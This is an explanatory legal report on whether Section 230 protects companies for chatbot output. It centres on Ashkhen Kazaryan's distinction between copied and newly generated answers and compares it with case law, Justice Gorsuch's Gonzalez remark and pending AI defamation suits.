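# Ashkhen Kazaryan on whether Section 230 shields generative AI output

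## What Section 230 says and what Kazaryan has said about AI

Ashkhen Kazaryan, a senior legal fellow at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, holds that Section 230 protects the company behind a chatbot only in some cases. The company has an argument for protection if the chatbot only copies passages from other people's websites, but probably has none if the answer is completely new.

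The US Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. It generally protects social networks, web forums and newspapers with comment sections from liability for what their users write. The law is hard to apply to generative AI because a chatbot's user asks a question, but the company's software produces the text that might cause harm.

### The text of the law

Congress was reacting to a 1995 ruling in which a New York state court treated Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of its users' posts because it moderated its forums. A service that never removed anything ran less risk. Senator Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230 with then-congressman Chris Cox, later called this a "crummy choice" between policing everything and policing nothing, in a talk covered by SiliconANGLE's *Internet under fire* (2026).

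The operative sentence, the 26-word § 230(c)(1), bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider." Ryan (2024), in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, divides the sentence into three questions: what an interactive computer service is, what a publisher or speaker is, and who counts as another information content provider. The statute defines "interactive computer service" and "information content provider" but leaves "publisher or speaker" for courts to interpret.

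Section 230(f)(2) defines an interactive computer service as a service or system that gives many users access to a computer server. The definition also covers providers of "access software," which includes tools to "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content." Social networks, web hosts and search engines all qualify. A chatbot that millions of people reach through a company's servers seems to qualify too, but that alone does little to settle whether Section 230 shields its output.

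The harder term is "information content provider," which § 230(f)(3) defines as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" that reaches people through the internet. A service that meets this definition for a piece of content has no protection for that content. Because of the words "in part," a company can lose protection without being the sole author. Courts usually ask whether the service materially contributed to whatever makes the content unlawful, rather than merely carrying or arranging it.

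Suppose someone falsely writes on Facebook that a neighbor stole from her employer. The writer is the information content provider, and the neighbor can sue the writer for defamation. Meta, which runs Facebook, provides the interactive computer service, and Section 230 blocks a suit that treats Meta as the publisher. Defamation claims arise under state law, so the block depends on § 230(e)(3), which rules out liability under any state law inconsistent with the section, as Fry (2024) notes in *The Fate of Section 230*. If a Meta employee wrote the same accusation on the company's own page, Section 230 would not protect Meta, because Meta would have created the information.

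The same newspaper can therefore be liable for its articles but not for the readers' comments underneath them. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) raises the question of whether a chatbot's reply is more like the article or the comment. If the chatbot is the speaker, the company behind it would seem to have no protection. Kazaryan says that conclusion holds for some replies but not others.

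### Why the First Amendment is a separate question

Kazaryan is a First Amendment lawyer and a Section 230 specialist, and she discusses both. The First Amendment limits government restrictions on speech, including damages awarded by a court, and protects people for what they say themselves. Section 230 protects a service from liability for what someone else said, even when the First Amendment doesn't protect the original speaker.

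Kazaryan illustrates the constitutional rule in a signed Techdirt article, *Section 230 Didn't Fail Rand Paul* (2026). Someone had posted a video falsely accusing Senator Paul of taking money from the Maduro government in Venezuela, and Paul wanted YouTube to be liable for leaving it up. Kazaryan replied that he should sue the person who made it. As a public official, he would have to meet the First Amendment standard set by the Supreme Court in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and prove that the speaker knew the claim was false or had serious doubts about it. Section 230 protects YouTube from liability for hosting the video.

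The statute can also end a case earlier. Chris Marchese of NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, called it a "procedural shortcut" at a briefing that Kazaryan moderated, the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's *The Future of Online Expression In The Trump Era* (2025). A judge asks whether the lawsuit is about a user's speech and, if it is, dismisses it without a long and expensive inquiry into whether the speech was true or what anyone knew. Congress can also change the statute, unlike the Constitution, by passing an ordinary law, as it did in 2018 for sex trafficking.

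So a company that loses Section 230 protection could still win its case. If a chatbot invented the accusation against Senator Paul, the company might have no statutory shield but could still argue that he cannot prove what *Sullivan* requires. That defense assumes that a chatbot's output counts as speech under the First Amendment, which courts have not settled. One argument that it should count is based on listeners' rights. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* compares a patient asking a chatbot about a diagnosis with the Americans whose right to receive communist propaganda by mail the Supreme Court upheld in 1965.

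### Kazaryan's work and her statements up to mid-2025

Kazaryan worked on platform law before she took up the AI question. She was director of civil liberties at TechFreedom, a technology policy group, from July 2016 to November 2020, according to Stand Together Trust's *Ash Kazaryan*. She then spent two years working on content regulation at Facebook, now Meta, according to WashingTech's *Tech Policy, the New Congress, and the Supreme Court* (2022). Her current biography, The Future of Free Speech's *Ashkhen Kazaryan*, adds that she was Meta's policy lead on Section 230 and has been a senior fellow at Stand Together, a philanthropic organization. Her work on the statute at a company it protects makes her well informed about how platforms rely on it, but readers may also want to bear that work in mind when she defends it.

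In 2023 she joined a panel on *Gonzalez v. Google*, the Supreme Court case on whether Section 230 covered YouTube's recommendation of terrorist videos. The other panelists listed by the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal association, were Boyd Garriott, Randolph May and Joel Thayer. The case matters to the AI debate because of a remark Justice Gorsuch made at oral argument, but neither the event listing nor Kazaryan's presence on the panel is evidence that she held a view on chatbots.

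Kazaryan came closer to the question in an undated interview with the Freedom Forum, which had made her a fellow. Asked for the biggest issues in her field, she named government attempts to regulate online speech, a problem she thought generative AI had complicated, and, separately, the debate over Section 230. She grouped generative AI with the printing press, broadcast radio and the internet as technologies that governments had tried to control and the First Amendment had shielded. She discussed Section 230 in terms of moderation and user-generated content, and did not connect it to generative AI. Judging by its title, her *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* article on AI has a similar focus. In it, she called the Missouri attorney general's "jawboning" of AI, meaning informal government pressure, a violation of the First Amendment.

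On April 23, 2025, Kazaryan moderated a briefing for congressional staff with panelists from the ACLU, the Foundation for American Innovation, NetChoice and the Heritage Foundation. It lasted about an hour and was largely about Section 230. When an audience member asked a question, she joked that "I was told I can't have opinions," but she did express a few. When Luke Hogg of the Foundation for American Innovation suggested that Congress would write a different law today, she answered that the Constitution was old too and she doubted he wanted to change that. She then rephrased his question, asking whether Section 230 would be the result if Congress were grappling with the question "should platforms be liable for third party user speech?" Her wording suggests that she sees the statute as being entirely about other people's speech, but it is weak evidence of a legal theory because she was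 a moderator clarifying a question.

The briefing barely covered AI output, and the little discussion there was came from Marchese, not Kazaryan. Near the end, Marchese asked what courts should do when a model's output harms someone, and said that "section 230 might offer some answers. It might not." Kazaryan closed by naming generative AI and liability among the topics for another discussion.

### The answer of October 2025

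Kazaryan gave her fullest known answer six months later, in a session called "Section 230's Free Expression Firewall" at the Future of Speech Online conference. Stand Together Trust and the Center for Democracy and Technology hosted the conference over a Tuesday and a Wednesday. The schedule entry for another session, Stand Together's *AI and the Future of Jawboning* (2025), is dated Tuesday, October 28, so the conference ran on October 28 and 29.

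Part of Sherman's report in *Future of Speech Online* paraphrases Kazaryan as saying that if a user asks for information and gets a completely new response, that response probably does not fall under Section 230. The word "probably" may be Kazaryan's or Sherman's.

In the part quoted directly, Kazaryan said "It depends," and gave an example. She imagined telling a chatbot, "Give me a paragraph from these five websites on this question." If "all the chatbot does is copy paste that information," she said, then "there is an argument to be made" for protection, because the chatbot is "not repurposing the information, it's not creating new speech," and is only taking paragraphs and showing them to the user. She ended by repeating that the matter was "very case-by-case."

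This report calls the first kind of output a new answer and the second a copied answer, though Kazaryan does not use these labels. The distinction follows the statute closely, though she cites no subsection in the quoted remarks. When a chatbot reproduces five paragraphs word for word from five websites, those websites created the information, and each is "another information content provider" in the ordinary sense. When the chatbot composes the reply, it is hard to identify anyone else who created the information.

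Kazaryan's quoted words are also more cautious than a short summary suggests. She said twice that there is an argument that a copied answer has protection, which is how a lawyer describes a position that a court could reject. Her example is also an easy one: the user picks the websites, asks for a paragraph from each, and gets exactly that. Most people instead ask a chatbot a question and get a few paragraphs that draw on many sources and match none of them. The reported remarks contain no example of that kind.

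Her mention of repurposing may indicate where she would put such cases. She said copying could qualify because it neither creates new speech nor repurposes information. Repurposing sounds broader than creating, since a summary of a news article might contain no new claim and still repurpose the article. If she meant the word strictly, the protection would cover little more than pure quotation. But this was a spoken answer on a panel, and it would be a mistake to read it as closely as a statute.

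Sherman credits the experts at the session, not Kazaryan alone, with the general view that protection for a chatbot depends on the case. Kazaryan added the example and the reason for it.

### Statements since the conference

The same month, The Future of Free Speech published *That Violates My Policies*, a long study of AI and expression that ranked the United States as the most speech-protective of six jurisdictions on generative AI. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) wrote its chapter on American law. Kazaryan is not among the study's authors, so the chapter presents her colleagues' views rather than hers. The think tank lists a 2026 edition among her publications but does not indicate which part she wrote.

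Her article on Senator Paul, published on January 22, 2026, is her most direct recent defense of Section 230. It is about platforms throughout, but one sentence has an implication for chatbots. Explaining why YouTube differs from a newspaper, she wrote that platforms "host speech created entirely by others, at unimaginable scale." That reasoning does not easily extend to a new answer generated by the company's own model, though she did not address this point.

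Also in 2026, she joined a panel at State of the Net, a technology policy conference. TechFreedom released the panel as the Tech Policy Podcast episode *The New Frontiers of Speech*. According to the episode summary, which does not mention Section 230, the subject was how the First Amendment should work in a world of algorithms and AI.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, held a conference for the law's thirtieth anniversary on Thursday, February 26, 2026. AI was a main topic, but two news reports on the conference quoted Kazaryan only on other subjects. Medill on the Hill, a student news service, quoted her calling algorithms tools of a platform's editorial discretion. SiliconANGLE quoted her on people with money and power abusing copyright takedown requests. In the same reports, Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, warned against a blanket rule that would deny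 AI systems protection, and Wyden said the law should not protect AI companies over content that their systems generate. Kazaryan's position from the previous October is somewhere between theirs.

Her most developed writing on AI output is a First Amendment filing of July 30, 2026. The Federal Trade Commission had proposed to treat some AI companies as deceiving consumers if their models suppressed accurate answers for ideological reasons. The Future of Free Speech (2026) named Kazaryan as the author of its objection. In the summary published with *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission*, Kazaryan (2026) argues that the outputs of generative models are protected expression. She compares developers' decisions about training material, model behavior and output policies with the editorial discretion that the Supreme Court recognized in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media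 platforms. She also argues that users have a right to receive what the models produce, and that the First Amendment has no general exception for speech the government considers false.

The summary does not mention Section 230, but it is relevant to her answer on chatbots. The more a chatbot's output reflects its developer's own choices, the stronger the developer's claim to First Amendment protection, and the harder it is to describe that output as information somebody else provided, which Section 230 immunity requires. Kazaryan's two positions are therefore compatible when a chatbot generates a new answer, since the developer would probably lack Section 230 immunity but would have a First Amendment defense. That connection is an inference from statements she made nine months apart to different audiences.

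## Judging whether a chatbot's answer is someone else's information

Kazaryan's distinction is between copied and new answers, but a lawsuit is usually about a particular statement, and one answer can contain four sentences copied from a newspaper and a fifth that the model made up. A judge applying her distinction would have to ask roughly these questions, in this order:

1. Which exact statement does the plaintiff say is unlawful?
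2. Where did its wording come from, and where did its claim come from?
3. What did the user supply?
4. What did the chatbot add?
5. Is that addition what makes the statement unlawful?

Kazaryan has not published a list like this. It is an inference from the statute and from the courts' material contribution test.

### The material contribution test

The leading case is about Roommates.com, a website that helped people with spare rooms find people who needed one. Subscribers had to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, as well as their roommate preferences on the same three points. Two fair housing groups sued under federal and California discrimination law. The company answered that its users were responsible for their own profiles.

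In *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), Chief Judge Kozinski, writing for a divided Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Roommates.com had no immunity for the questions it wrote, the answers it required people to pick from menus, or the search and email tools that used those answers to hide listings. The site did have immunity for "Additional Comments," a blank box where subscribers described themselves and the roommate they wanted. Some subscribers wrote racial preferences there, but the company had not asked for them and published them as written. Immunity therefore differed between parts of the same profile, which is a good reason to start with the individual statements in a chatbot's answer rather than the whole answer.

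Kozinski interpreted "development" to mean "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness," not just adding to the content. He reasoned that under a looser definition, almost anything a website does would count as development, and the immunity would disappear. In his examples, an operator who corrects the spelling of a user's post or trims its length stays immune if the edits are unrelated to what makes the post illegal. But deleting "not" from "[Name] did not steal the artwork" would forfeit immunity, because it turns an innocent message into a libel.

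In the opinion, Kozinski also told courts to resolve close cases in favor of immunity. But he was worried about claims that a website had tacitly encouraged its users, and it's doubtful that the same leniency extends to a company whose own software wrote the sentence. He also treated "creation" and "development" as separate grounds for losing immunity. When a model composes a sentence, a plaintiff can argue that the company created it. If the judge agrees, they may not need to consider development.

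### Quoting, retrieval and free generation

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argue that whether Section 230 immunity applies depends heavily on how a system produces its text. An extractive system can only find relevant passages and quote them, as Google does when it puts a highlighted paragraph from a website above its search results.

A generative model writes its answer piece by piece, predicting each piece from the prompt and the words it has already written. Training makes it imitate patterns in a huge body of text, but it does not normally look up documents as it writes. It can still reproduce some passages exactly, especially ones that appeared often in its training data.

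In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for relevant pages and puts their text into the model's prompt before the model writes an answer. This makes accurate answers more likely, but the model can still paraphrase badly, merge two sources or add something that neither contains. Henderson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, who found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences produced by generative search engines. Current systems are probably much better, but a link beside a sentence still doesn't prove that the linked page contains the same claim.

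Kazaryan's phrase "copy paste" describes what the output looks like more than how the chatbot produces it. A generative chatbot asked for a paragraph from a website will often write it out again, and may change a word. A judge would need to compare the output with the website, and the best evidence would probably be a record of the prompt and the pages retrieved.

### Five answers about a builder

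Suppose a user names five websites and asks a chatbot for a paragraph from each about a local builder. One falsely says that the builder took deposits and never did the work, and the chatbot reproduces that paragraph word for word. This is the example in Sherman's report with a false statement added, so Kazaryan's argument for protection covers it. The material contribution test also favors protection, because the chatbot added nothing to the website's claim or wording.

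This has good precedent. Law professor Eugene Volokh notes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT* that courts have protected even individuals who copy online text into their own posts. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, in which a man complained that a Google result wrongly linked him to a case of indecency with a child. Google won because it had only made automated changes to other people's text, such as removing spaces and altering the font.

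But copying can still put a company's immunity at risk. Henderson and colleagues found that Google had answered a question about what to do during a seizure by extracting a website's list of things *not* to do. This reversed the list's meaning, much like the editor who deletes "not," and they think a court might refuse immunity for it. Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property law, so it would not help the company if the five websites sued for copyright infringement.

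Suppose the user asks for a summary of the five pages, with citations. Kazaryan doesn't make clear whether she would count a summary as repurposing. Under the material contribution test, the judge would compare each challenged sentence with its source. If the claim that the builder kept deposits appears in both the summary and the cited page, the harmful claim came from the page.

Summaries are harder to judge when they combine true facts into a false statement. In a lawsuit described by the Congressional Research Service, a man alleged that an AI summary on Microsoft's Bing had mixed facts about him with facts about someone with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Each fact may have had a source, but the accusation came from combining them. Roommates.com suggests that Microsoft would have a weak claim to protection for such a statement. Citations wouldn't necessarily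 help. A German court, applying German law, treated Google's AI Overviews as Google's own statements and noted that the cited sources did not support them, according to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*.

A faithful paraphrase of a false source is the hardest of the five. For example, a website might falsely say the builder "pocketed deposits from a dozen families," and the chatbot might say he "took money from twelve households and kept it." If "information" in the statute means the claim, someone else provided it, but if it means the wording, the company's software created it.

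The material contribution test favors protection here, because the accusation was already false and damaging before the chatbot restated it. Volokh, who thinks AI companies are generally liable for libels their models invent, accepts that they may still be immune when a model accurately restates or summarizes its training data. Kazaryan's reported words don't settle the question, because the chatbot's answer is neither "completely new" nor copied and pasted. Protection seems somewhat more likely than not under Roommates.com, but that is an inference from the case, and Kazaryan hasn't endorsed it.

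An invented accusation is much easier to judge. Suppose the user asks what is known about the builder, and the chatbot replies that a court convicted him of fraud in 2019, a claim found in no source. Kazaryan thinks a completely new response probably falls outside Section 230, and that covers this answer. The test gives the same result because the chatbot added the libelous part. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with similar claims that Google's Bard chatbot had spread false sexual assault accusations against him, as Claims Journal (2026) reported.

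In the last example, the user herself writes that the builder stole her deposit, asks the chatbot to improve the writing, and posts the result. Kazaryan's reported remarks don't address editing. If the chatbot only fixes the grammar, Kozinski's spelling example suggests that the company keeps its protection. If the chatbot adds that the builder also cheated elderly customers, the company probably has no protection for that new allegation.

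Much real editing falls in between, since a model can make a false accusation more persuasive without adding a fact. *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about fraudulent investment ads, suggests that such editing could be risky for companies. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, quotes the judge's view that Meta's AI tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta." Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, quotes a broader passage in which the judge treats optimizing an ad's appearance to drive engagement as enough to lose immunity. The judge was ruling on allegations, not proven facts, and he later dismissed the case under securities law. Goldman says the decision can be read to mean that Section 230 covers verbatim replication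 but not newly created material, which is close to Kazaryan's distinction.

### Is the company a creator?

Matt Perault, Volokh and Chris Cox, the law's co-author, hold that the company helps create what its chatbot writes. Perault, who is head of AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz according to Lawfare, argued in 2023 that courts would probably find that language models develop content, both when they draft text on a topic and when they summarize search results. He warned that such rulings would lead companies to restrict their products to avoid lawsuits, and that smaller companies would struggle with the legal costs.

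Cox was blunter in a 2023 interview quoted by Reason. He said a provider "must not have contributed to the creation or development of the content at issue," so Section 230 would be no defense when ChatGPT creates illegal content. This is persuasive for the invented fraud conviction, but it can't be a complete rule if any contribution counts, because Kozinski would still protect someone whose only contribution was to correct the spelling of a libel.

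Volokh's version is more careful because he focuses on accusations that no third party had made. He adds two practical arguments. The first is that readers will give an accusation more weight if it comes from the AI program itself than if they can see it comes from a stranger's blog post. The second is that Section 230 normally leaves the victim someone else to sue, even if that person is hard to find or has no money, whereas immunity for an invented libel would leave nobody. The second argument is weaker when a user deliberately asks for a false story, since the user may then be a realistic defendant.

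In March 2023, Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, made the opposite case in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She argued that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it and that its output consists of third-party information from the web. She therefore likened it to the "Additional Comments" box, or to Google's search snippets and autocomplete suggestions, for which courts had granted immunity.

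The comparison with the comment box is not very convincing, because Roommates.com displayed what its subscribers typed and a chatbot's user doesn't type the sentences it displays. It also doesn't matter much that the user takes the first step. Roommates.com similarly argued that its subscribers took the last step by triggering publication of their own profiles, and Kozinski replied that a projectionist who starts a film isn't its sole producer. Autocomplete is a better comparison, but the courts protected it because a suggested phrase only shows that other websites and users have connected a name with certain terms, and an invented conviction doesn't show that anyone has made the connection.

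Miers has since changed her mind about whether Section 230 protects chatbot output. She told Reason that chatbots do more than remix third-party content, and that providers are "at least partial 'creators'" of the output and so outside Section 230. She still thinks it would be hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards, and she favors a new immunity designed for generative AI. Her 2023 article is still a useful statement of the case for protection, but it no longer reflects her view.

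### The dispute over remixing

The remixing argument relies on the fact that a model learns its word patterns mostly from text that other people wrote. Volokh replies that the same is true of humans, and that if he wrote a defamatory post by taking each word from a different web page, he would still be responsible for the accusation. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* adds that the defense should fail whenever a plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist in any form until the chatbot published it.

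The premise is also not quite right, because some of the training material comes from the company. Henderson and colleagues point out that developers hire contractors to write sample answers and rate outputs, which makes the developer look more like a company producing its own speech. This could discourage developers from training chatbots to be safer, since that training may also weaken their claim to immunity. Even Miers, replying to a reader in 2023, said that remixing wasn't the strongest argument and that she would rely more on the user's role.

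The argument that a chatbot remixes other people's information is stronger when the output repeats a claim that the company can trace to a particular source. The company can then name another information content provider, which it can't do by pointing to billions of pages of training data.

### Purnell's five conditions

Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts that humans remix words too but thinks the comparison breaks down at the scale of the internet. In the James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025), he treats AI companies as intermediaries in most cases, on the ground that liability for everything a model writes could destroy the technology. He would make an exception for invented defamation, but only when all of these conditions hold:

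- Nobody can reasonably trace the accusation to an existing source.
- The user did not ask for the accusation or put it in the prompt.
- The company has received a notice that identifies the prompt and output and explains why the claim is false.
- The victim has suffered actual harm.
- The company has failed to correct or otherwise mitigate the problem within a reasonable time.

The first two conditions fit the statute fairly well, because they are about who created the accusation. The other three are harder to find in it. Ignoring a complaint about a sentence does not change who created it, and plaintiffs usually prove harm after the immunity question is resolved. Kozinski also held that one website can be both an interactive computer service and an information content provider, which weakens Purnell's starting point that chatbots generally fit the first definition and not the second.

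Purnell offers the conditions tentatively. They may fit current doctrine, but they might work better as an amendment to the law. He objects to leaving the matter to case-by-case rulings because even a company that wins may face long and costly proceedings, but he concedes that each of his terms will need "case-by-case calibration."

In the case of the builder with the invented fraud conviction, Purnell's rule would protect the company until the builder had reported the error, suffered actual harm and given the company a reasonable time to fix it. Kazaryan's answer implies that the company probably never had Section 230 protection.

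## Justice Gorsuch's remark and what courts have decided since

Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar distinction at the oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* on February 21, 2023, more than two years before Kazaryan gave her answer about chatbots. The family of a woman killed in an ISIS attack had sued Google because YouTube recommended ISIS videos, and AI writing came up only as a comparison.

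### What Gorsuch said

In the official transcript of *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2023), Gorsuch starts with § 230(f)(4), which lists picking, choosing, analyzing and digesting content among the functions of access software.

Gorsuch asked Eric Schnapper, the family's lawyer, to accept that Section 230 normally protects a company that does only the things on that list, and that a company becomes a content provider under § 230(f)(3) by doing something beyond them. He then turned to the Ninth Circuit's rule that Section 230 protects whatever a company provides using "neutral tools." As he understood Schnapper's argument, the Ninth Circuit was wrong because AI can generate content even when it follows neutral rules.

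Gorsuch said that "artificial intelligence generates poetry, it generates polemics today," and that this would be content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content." He added, "And that is not protected." His next words were "Let's assume that's right, okay?"

Gorsuch made the assumption so that he could ask about YouTube's "up next" suggestions. The Court could treat them as YouTube's own content, treat them as mere picking and choosing, or send the case back for the Ninth Circuit to consider whether an algorithm had generated content. Schnapper said this was "not our theory" but that he preferred it to what Google's lawyer was about to propose.

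The Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots aren't protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says* overstates the remark by presenting it as his position. Gorsuch was restating another lawyer's argument and asking everyone to assume it was right. But he later returned to the idea while questioning Malcolm Stewart, who was arguing for the federal government, and again used AI as his example of unprotected content. He probably found the idea at least plausible.

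Neither lawyer accepted Gorsuch's reading of § 230(f)(4). Schnapper said the list applied only to companies that supply software, such as the diskettes that CompuServe and Prodigy customers used to get online in 1996. Stewart made the more important objection, that a company doing the things on the list can still claim Section 230's protection, but only against liability for third-party content. A job site that used race to decide who saw which listings could still be liable for how it sorted them, even though the listings were other people's content.

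A justice's remark at argument has no legal force, and the Court did not rule on the issue in *Gonzalez*. Justice Barrett had asked whether the Gonzalez family's claim would fail if the plaintiffs lost a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*. In May 2023 the Court unanimously rejected the *Taamneh* claims under antiterrorism law. It then sent *Gonzalez* back to the Ninth Circuit in a three-page unsigned opinion that, as AEI notes, "decline[d] to address" Section 230.

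### Digesting and copying

Section 230 would not protect a poem or an invented accusation under either Gorsuch's distinction or Kazaryan's. The two may differ over summaries. Digesting a report means condensing it, usually in new words, so Gorsuch's distinction could protect a chatbot that accurately summarizes five web pages about a builder. But Kazaryan's only example of protected output is copied and pasted text, and one reason she gave for protecting it was that the chatbot was not repurposing the information.

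The list in § 230(f)(4) also includes "translate," and a translation replaces nearly every word of the original. Congress evidently expected some covered services to change the wording of other people's content, which is a good argument against limiting protection to exact quotation.

Stewart's objection weakens the argument. If § 230(f)(4) only determines who can claim protection, a company that digests content must still show that someone else provided the information in the digest. It could probably show this for an accurate summary of a false web page, but would have more trouble with the Bing summary that allegedly confused two men with similar names.

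Kazaryan is not known to have commented publicly on Gorsuch's remark. Her Federalist Society panel on *Gonzalez* took place on January 24, 2023, four weeks before the argument, according to the Free State Foundation's *Panel Discusses Gonzalez v. Google and the Future of Section 230 Immunity* (2023). Her policy paper on recommendation algorithms, *I Built This Algo Brick by Brick* (2025), describes how the case ended but does not mention the remark.

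### Algorithms as editorial tools

Kazaryan has said much more about recommendations, the subject of *Gonzalez*. Medill on the Hill reported that, at the Cato Institute's conference in February 2026, she called algorithms "just tools that platforms are using to solidify their editorial discretion" and said the Supreme Court had said the same.

She was almost certainly referring to *Moody v. NetChoice*, which her 2025 paper cites for the same point. The case involved challenges to Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. The majority wrote that a platform makes expressive choices when it selects and orders other people's posts under its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. But the Court sent both challenges back because the lower courts had not properly considered the full range of the laws' applications. Kazaryan acknowledges that the formal holding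 was about this procedural issue.

The majority also did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behavior and apply none of the platform's own content standards. Kazaryan's paper attributes this reservation to Justice Barrett's concurrence and calls it "narrow and mostly theoretical," but it is also in the majority opinion and already matters in practice. Illinois has sued TikTok, alleging that its feed works this way and aims only to keep people watching.

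*Anderson v. TikTok*, which the Third Circuit decided less than two months after *Moody*, is a bigger difficulty for Kazaryan. A child had died after attempting a dangerous viral challenge, and her family alleged that TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of it to her. The trial judge dismissed the case in 2022, describing algorithms as "tools" that were "well within the range of publisher functions covered by Section 230," according to the Federalist Society.

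The Third Circuit revived the case, reasoning from *Moody* that if a platform's curation is its own speech under the First Amendment, it is also its own speech under Section 230, which therefore does not protect it. Some Ninth Circuit judges took a similar view in *Doe v. Meta* in April 2026, according to AEI. Under these judges' reasoning, Kazaryan's description of algorithms as editorial tools weakens the platforms' Section 230 defense, even though it strengthens their First Amendment defense.

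In her paper, she calls the Third Circuit's distinction "deeply flawed." TikTok did not alter the video or add anything to it, so in her view the court confused presenting content with creating it. She also argues that no platform can host users' posts without ordering and filtering them, so Section 230 would protect almost nothing if those choices made the posts the platform's own speech.

This reply is persuasive as a reading of the statute. The statute uses the word "publisher," and publishers choose and arrange other people's work. Whether that choice is expressive is a separate question from who provided the work. Gorsuch made this point to Stewart 18 months before *Anderson*, saying that editorial functions might count as "some form of content in our First Amendment jurisprudence," but that "here, they're shielded by 230."

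The government's argument in *Gonzalez* is harder to answer. Stewart argued that a suit over a recommendation is about the platform's own conduct, so the court is not treating the platform as the publisher of the recommended video. He did not claim that recommending a video makes it the platform's speech. Justice Kavanaugh objected that because every website organizes content, this reading would leave Section 230 "somewhat meaningless." Stewart replied that few laws regulate the order in which websites show content, so few of these suits would succeed. In her paper, Kazaryan says less about this argument than about the claim that recommending is creating, although she does call any line between hosting and recommending unworkable.

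Her reply to *Anderson* also has limited use for chatbots. It works for TikTok because a user made the video, but no user made a chatbot's new answer. The law firm Crowell argues that Section 230's protections extend to generative AI platforms, and discusses two earlier rulings, *Force v. Facebook* and *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, in which appeals courts protected sites that recommended users' posts. Those rulings better support protecting answers that a chatbot copies than new ones it generates.

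Even copied answers could lose Section 230 protection under *Anderson*. A plaintiff could accept that a website wrote the paragraph but argue that showing it was the chatbot company's own speech. Kazaryan's example partly avoids this problem because the user names the five websites. The Third Circuit suggested that TikTok might have had a better case if the girl had found the video by searching for it, and a request for paragraphs from named websites is more like a search than a feed.

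### How the AI lawsuits have proceeded

Lawsuits over chatbots have done little to settle these questions, partly because Section 230 is often not the main issue. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims go ahead.

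An expert told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had not used Section 230 as a defense, and he took this as a sign that some companies doubt it would work. That is a reasonable inference, but a company might also leave the defense out to avoid an unfavorable precedent, or because it is awkward to argue both that the chatbot's words are the company's protected speech and that somebody else provided them. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not produce a ruling on the question.

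The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found that plaintiffs and companies were fighting many of the first conversational AI cases on theories that do not depend on Section 230. One such theory is defective design, in which the plaintiff sues over how the company built the product rather than over a particular sentence. The plaintiff says the company should have made the product safer, for example with age checks or a way to interrupt conversations about self-harm.

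The Ninth Circuit allowed a design claim against Snap to proceed in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). The parents of two boys killed in a high-speed car crash blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The court held that the claim did not treat Snap as a publisher, because Snap could have changed the filter without monitoring anyone's messages.

If a judge accepts the same argument about a chatbot, it may not matter whether the chatbot's answer was copied or new. Kazaryan's distinction is about who provided the information, and a design claim can get past Section 230 without settling that. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the design was defective and caused the harm.

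OpenAI's response to a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University also relies mainly on ordinary tort law. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. By contrast, Meta relied on Section 230 when it asked a Los Angeles judge in June 2026 to overturn a verdict over social media addiction. It argued that the plaintiff was addicted to third-party content, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. It is harder for a chatbot company to argue that text generated by its own model is third-party content.

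*Wolf River Electric v. Google* could be a more direct test. In late 2024, the Minnesota solar contractor noticed customers canceling their contracts. According to PPC Land, former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River. The company filed a defamation suit in state court in March 2025, blaming Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above its search results. Google then moved the case to federal court.

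Wolf River says none of the pages the overview cited reported such a lawsuit, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*. If that is true, the accusation was new, and Google would probably lose a Section 230 defense under either Kazaryan's distinction or Gorsuch's. If one of the pages contained the accusation, Google could argue that it had digested somebody else's information. Daily Journal describes the case as pending.

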